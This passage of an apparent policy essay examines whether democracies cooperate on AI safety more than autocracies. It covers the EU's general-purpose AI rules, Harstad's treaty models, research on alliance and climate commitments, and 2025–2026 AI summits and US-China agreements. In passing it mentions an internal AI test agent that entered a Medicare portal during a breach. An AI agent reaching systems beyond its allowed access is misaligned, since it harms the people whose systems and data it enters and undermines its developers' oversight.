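National rules can have the same effect. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the European Union's rules on general-purpose AI models, which developers can adapt to many tasks. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand information, test models, require changes, and order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever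 is higher.

These rules exist to protect Europeans. But a developer that makes a model safer to satisfy the Commission will usually sell the same model in Australia and Brazil, because maintaining two versions is expensive. Users there get a safer product even though their governments did nothing and they have no vote in Europe.

Illinois may protect outsiders in a similar way on a smaller scale. In July 2026 it adopted a law that requires audits of large AI developers. If an auditor finds that a company monitors its AI agents poorly and the company fixes this, the better monitoring protects every website those agents might reach, including those in other countries.

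A safety rule benefits people in every country when it changes the model or the company, for example by requiring safer training, better security or closer monitoring. Rights to receive a warning, complain or claim compensation belong to particular people, and legislators usually give them only to those within their jurisdiction. After the breach, Australians benefited from OpenAI's better monitoring but had no right to know what had happened.

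Even protections that cross borders have gaps. The EU's rules cover models that companies place on the European market, so a company can avoid them by keeping a model out of Europe. They also exempt military and national security uses. An internal test agent like the one that entered the Medicare portal may fall outside the rules if the company never intends to release the model. The law defines the serious risks it covers by their effect on the European market, which gives regulators little reason to look for dangers that threaten only people elsewhere. A company could also satisfy some requirements with a filter that works only for European users.

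A government can also remove protections that its citizens no longer want. If European voters decided that the rules were slowing their economy, the Commission might relax them, and Australians would lose the benefit without having had a say. Countries with large markets can set their own rules, as Australia plans to, because AI companies want to sell and build data centres there. A small, poor country has much less bargaining power and would have to rely on whatever protection richer countries chose for themselves.

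## Whether democracies cooperate and keep agreements better

Democracies with little demand for global safety goods could still provide more of them than autocracies if other governments can trust them to keep agreements. Political scientists disagree about whether elections make a government's promises more trustworthy.

### Promises that are hard to break

In Harstad's treaty between two countries, with *a* = 1 and *k* = 0, each country contributes 2 units and gets 2, compared with 1.5 if there were no treaty. A country that secretly goes back to contributing 1 gets 2.5 that year, a gain of 0.5. If the partner finds out, the treaty ends, and the cheater loses 0.5 in every later year. Harstad shows that complying pays if

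q ≥ 1/d − 1

Here q is the chance that the partner discovers the cheating, and d is the weight a leader gives to next year's result compared with this year's. If d is 0.8, a 25% chance of discovery is enough to deter her from cheating, but if d is 0.6, the chance must be at least 67%.

Suppose an election brings in a more reluctant leader, with a *k* of 0.2. He would gain 0.72 in the first year by cheating and lose only 0.28 a year if the treaty ended. With d at 0.8, he complies only if the chance of being caught is at least 64%. If the real chance is 40%, the first leader would keep the treaty and the second would break it.

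But if he needs the consent of a legislature whose *k* is still 0, the legislature will refuse and the treaty survives. In this model, adding veto holders can only make a promise safer, because the country can't go back on it unless the veto holder who finds contributing easiest agrees. Harstad suggests this may help explain why democracies find it worthwhile to negotiate more treaties than other states do.

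The protection works only where the law lets someone veto withdrawal, and American law often doesn't. President Obama joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote. The United States left under Trump in 2020, returned under Biden in 2021 and left again under Trump in January 2026. The official price on carbon also changed with the party in power.

Voters may also protect agreements. Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith argued in *Punishing the Prince* (2008) that foreign governments can punish a leader instead of a country, by refusing to cooperate with a leader who has cheated until someone else takes office. Voters who want the cooperation back then have a reason to remove the cheater, and a leader who expects this is less likely to cheat. An autocrat's supporters risk losing their privileges if they replace him, so the breakdown in cooperation may last as long as he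 stays in power.

Voters can restore cooperation by replacing a leader who abandons an agreement, but only if they care enough about the lost cooperation. American voters re-elected Trump in 2024 after he had withdrawn from the Paris Agreement in his first term. Foreign governments must also believe that the leader was responsible for the withdrawal. If they think that half of the electorate shares his views, a new president won't fully restore their trust.

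Edward Mansfield, Helen Milner and Peter Rosendorff proposed a different mechanism in *Why Democracies Cooperate More* (2002). When the economy does badly, voters can't easily tell whether their leader protected favoured industries or was unlucky. A trade agreement helps them tell, because other members will complain loudly if the leader breaks the rules. If nobody complains, voters have less reason to blame her for a recession. An elected leader therefore gains more from signing than an autocrat does, and data on trade agreements after the Second World War fitted this prediction.

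The argument that elections deter leaders from breaking agreements applies to AI only if someone can detect and report violations. Exporters notice a new tariff when they have to pay it, but foreign governments and voters at home may never learn that a company skipped a safety test. Without inspectors or a duty to report, a leader who breaks an AI agreement has little reason to fear losing an election over it.

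### Why elections can also weaken a promise

Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch challenged the view that democracies keep their commitments better in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004). They argued that majorities in a democracy shift, so the people who benefit from promising to defend an ally may be out of power when the ally is attacked, and the new majority can decide that the war isn't worth fighting. Their data on past wars suggested that democratic allies were less likely than others to fight alongside a partner.

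Brett Ashley Leeds had reached nearly the opposite result a year earlier in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*. She looked at what each treaty obliged its members to do and found that democracies were less likely to violate those obligations. Much of the disagreement is probably about what counts as unreliable. A state that promised only to consult its ally and stays out of the war has kept its commitment. In 2009 Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel found that nondemocracies became more likely to break their alliances when a new leader relied on different supporters, while democracies did not.

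So elections probably don't make democracies bad at keeping formal military treaties. This is less clear for promises with weaker legal force, such as the American pledge under the Paris agreement.

Ratification is a second problem, because a country's legislature must approve a promise before it is binding. Suppose two negotiators agree that their countries should contribute 4 units in total. A legislature with a *k* of 0.7 will accept a share of at most about 1.92. If only one country has such a legislature, the other can cover the difference and still gain. If both do, they can offer at most 3.85 together, and the deal fails although both negotiators wanted it. A smaller treaty, with up to 1.6 from each country, would pass.

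Governments can respond by negotiating less demanding treaties from the start. This doesn't always reduce how much of the good is provided, since such a treaty is easier to join and may attract more members than the small coalition an ambitious one can hold together. The American Constitution makes ratification especially hard because it requires the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 of the 100 can always block a treaty.

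The veto that protects an agreement from repeal can also stop a country from entering it. Harstad shows this with two parties that must agree on any change of policy. Suppose the benefit of a safety rule in each period is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. One party wants the rule whenever the benefit is above 0.2, and the other, more sceptical party wants it only when the benefit is above 0.8. If the sceptical party could later drop the rule on its own, it would accept the rule 20% of the time. If it needs the other party's consent to drop the rule, and gives the next period a weight of 0.9, it will accept the rule only when today's benefit is above about 0.96, or about 4% of the time.

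Companies can push in the same direction. In Harstad's version of a standard lobbying model, a government acting alone contributes

x = a(1 + α₁)/(1 + α₂) − k

where α₁ is the share of the beneficiaries who have organised a lobby, and α₂ is the share of those who bear the cost. If both sides are equally organised, lobbying changes nothing. If half of the cost-bearing side has a lobby and the beneficiaries have none, a country with *a* = 1 and *k* = 0 cuts its contribution from 1 to 0.67. AI safety fits the second case fairly well, since a handful of companies would bear most of the cost and the beneficiaries are everyone.

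Autocracies have this problem too, because the owners of the largest companies may belong to the winning coalition. Bättig and Bernauer argue that open competition between interest groups can even help the public, since industry has traditionally been better than its opponents at lobbying behind closed doors. They point to the ozone agreements, where some businesses and environmental groups supported the same side.

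Finally, leaders may not want their promises to be strong. A leader who expects to lose office has a motive to sign a treaty that binds her successor more than herself, while one who hopes to stay has a motive to make compliance depend on her re-election. Marco Battaglini and Harstad analyze the second case in *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (2020). Voters who care about the environment have more reason to re-elect a president if her opponent would ignore the treaty, so she prefers a treaty with penalties too small to make him comply. The resulting treaties require more than she would otherwise have promised, and countries often fail to comply fully.

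### Climate promises and emissions

If this is right, democracies should do better on measures of promises than on measures of results. Bättig and Bernauer's study of 185 countries from 1990 to 2004 is the most direct test. They scored each country's political commitment from 0 to 1, based on whether and how quickly it ratified the 1992 UN climate convention and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, whether it filed its latest climate report on time, and how often it paid its contributions to the convention's secretariat on time.

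They compared these scores with ratings of political rights from the American organisation Freedom House, controlling for income, trade, exposure to climate change and, in most of the analyses, economic growth and emissions in 1990. Then they did the same for three measures of carbon dioxide emissions, rescaled so that a higher score meant a bigger contribution to protecting the climate. The effects below are for a country moving from China's level of democracy to Canada's.

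| Outcome, scored from 0 to 1 | Effect of more democracy |
|---|---|
| Political commitment | Better by about 0.19 |
| Level of emissions per person | Better by about 0.06 |
| Growth of emissions per person | No detectable effect |
| Emissions relative to income, and their trend | Worse by about 0.14 |

The third measure compares a country with the path that rich European countries followed as they grew. Bättig and Bernauer call this analysis somewhat problematic because fossil fuel production dominates the result. They are also wary of the one favourable result on emissions, because they claimed that democracies try harder to improve, and the growth of emissions tests that better than the level does.

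They then subtracted each country's commitment score from its emissions score, and found that democracy and income both widened the gap between commitments and emissions. Norway, for example, scored 0.83 on commitment while its greenhouse gas emissions per person rose by 1.8% a year. Germany scored 0.85 and cut its emissions per person by 1.3% a year.

Transport may explain part of the gap. Democracy had no detectable effect on the growth of emissions from electricity and heat, but more democratic countries did worse on transport. Voters drive and will object to restrictions on driving, whereas a government can regulate a power station without most people noticing. The transport result is only weakly significant, though, and strengthens only when Bättig and Bernauer drop 1990 emissions from the analysis.

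Countries can also raise their commitment scores through acts that require little sacrifice. The Kyoto Protocol set no limits on emissions from developing countries, so China could ratify it without having to limit its own. China scored 0.65 and the United States 0.63, although emissions per person were rising by 4.4% a year in China and 0.1% in the United States.

Later studies mostly confirm the first half of the finding and qualify the second. Vegard Tørstad, Håkon Sælen and Live Bøyum (2020) found that more democratic countries made more ambitious pledges under the Paris agreement. Per Fredriksson and Eric Neumayer (2013) found that stricter climate policies were associated with a country's accumulated experience of democracy but not with its current level of democracy. Marina Povitkina (2018) studied 144 countries from 1970 to 2011 and found that more democracy was associated with lower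 emissions only where corruption was low. Very corrupt democracies did no better than autocracies.

Democracies may still have some advantage on AI safety, but mainly those that are well established and have little corruption. The evidence also suggests giving a government's signature on an agreement very little weight until it has given something up to honour it.

### Who signed what on AI

Since 2023, governments have held a series of summits on AI and published a joint text at each. They have also backed the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. If democracies were more willing to sign the summit texts, China should be missing from them more often than the United States or Britain.

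| Text | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| International AI Safety Report, January 2025 | Backed | Backed | Backed |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed |
| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Did not back | Backed | Backed |
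| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed |

Since the start of 2025, China has signed all four texts in the table and the United States has signed two. But most of the other signatures came from democracies, including France, Germany, Canada, Japan and India, which all signed in Paris. The American position changed after a change of president, so it fits the argument about turnover better than any argument about democracy in general.

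The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President Vance warned against excessive regulation, while the British government said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. The statement was mostly about making AI open, inclusive and sustainable, and contained little on how to prevent a catastrophe. A government that wanted stronger safety rules could reasonably have refused to sign it, so the British refusal is weak evidence that Britain had little interest in safety.

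The New Delhi declaration was signed by 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States. It was non-binding and relied largely on measures that companies choose for themselves. The head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the same summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. He could still sign because the declaration included no measures he opposed.

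The number of countries backing the Safety Report fell from 30 for its first edition to 29 for its second. The country that left was the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies. The European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, supported both editions. The first edition's total of 33 backers includes these three organisations, while the second edition's 29 counts only countries, so comparing the two figures overstates the fall.

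Anyone can read the report, which makes it a global public good, though a modest one. The American withdrawal didn't stop other governments from paying for it or American scientists from contributing. Backing the report didn't oblige China to change what Chinese companies build.

Democracies have gone further than China in signing a legally binding treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states, opened the first such treaty for signature in September 2024. Britain, the European Union and the United States signed it on the first day. It mainly protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it exempts national security, so it would do little about a race between states. It also binds a country only after that country ratifies it.

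China has put more effort into building an institution of its own. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai. China's plans stress sharing AI with poorer countries as well as managing its risks. A year later, at the annual AI conference in Shanghai, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly from the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

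These partnerships could benefit countries that the American-led supply agreements leave out. China also gains influence from them, as it did from selling vaccines in 2021. But the partnerships can't do much to contain dangerous frontier systems, because few of the partners are likely to be building any.

Neither the United States nor China endorsed the principles on military AI that 35 of 85 countries backed at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The principles included human responsibility for AI weapons.

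### What Washington and Beijing agreed

An agreement between the United States and China would matter more than any of these texts, since the two countries could change how most frontier systems are built. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

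The two governments announced the results separately. The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, and named the new talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. China's statement called them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The two sides were to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

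In a speech in New York on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange their best practices for evaluating and testing advanced AI models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He said the two countries had already agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and added that nobody should have illusions about their differences.

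Countries could provide a global safety good by sharing test methods, and they would give up fairly little because a better test need not reveal how to build a stronger model. An alert channel would require them to give up even less, but VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, reported on 16 November that the channel was still not operational and that communication relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

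Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for the two countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes. He said AI should not act on its own in "major military actions".

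The second phrase is narrower than the first, and it is hard to know which one describes the deal. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding was not in any written statement released after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

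In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi had already affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written summary of their meeting. The 2026 understanding covers far more decisions but is less firmly recorded. It may still be a small step forward, since neither country endorsed the written principles in Spain nine months earlier.

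Trump went further than Bessent in describing the results. He told reporters he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", and told Fox News the two would work together on "reasonable regulations" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). He also ruled out any regulation that would destroy trillions of dollars of value, and said "whoever wins SI wins". In his speech to APEC leaders, he promised to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI (WOKV, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*).

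The public accounts of the Shenzhen meeting do not describe any exchange of test methods or report that the alert channel had opened. The military understanding is therefore the main result on AI, and outsiders would find it very hard to prove a breach.

APEC itself produced less. Its 21 members adopted the Shenzhen Outlook, which City News Service's *APEC Leaders Adopt Shenzhen Outlook on Trade Digitalization, Supply Chains, AI* (2026) says preserves the group's voluntary and non-binding approach. China had pushed for AI regulation during its year as chair, but the leaders only praised APEC's efforts to advance discussion of it, such as its AI initiative, according to ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026). They had adopted that initiative a year earlier in South Korea. APEC works by consensus, so one reluctant member can weaken a text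 that the other twenty would accept.

The clearest changes in conduct that week concerned competition. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The State Department had just announced a declaration in which nine partners promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. The partners included Qatar and the United Arab Emirates as well as Britain, Japan and India, so membership follows American alliances and interests more than type of government.

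Bessent saw no conflict between this rivalry and the understanding on military AI. He said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is a version of the argument that a democratic lead protects everyone, and it gives a government a reason to talk about safety without slowing AI development.

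The chip limits might still help safety if they delay dangerous systems in China. They might also make Beijing less willing to share test results, which would undermine what Bessent said he expected from the dialogue. Neither effect is easy to measure yet.

The September and November agreements also make little use of the features that are supposed to make democracies reliable. Congress has not ratified them, so it cannot veto a reversal. Voters and foreign governments have no public means of checking compliance. Much of the arrangement depends on Trump and Xi personally, as Trump seemed to recognise when he promised Xi that there will never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump's term ends in January 2029, while Xi has no term limit.
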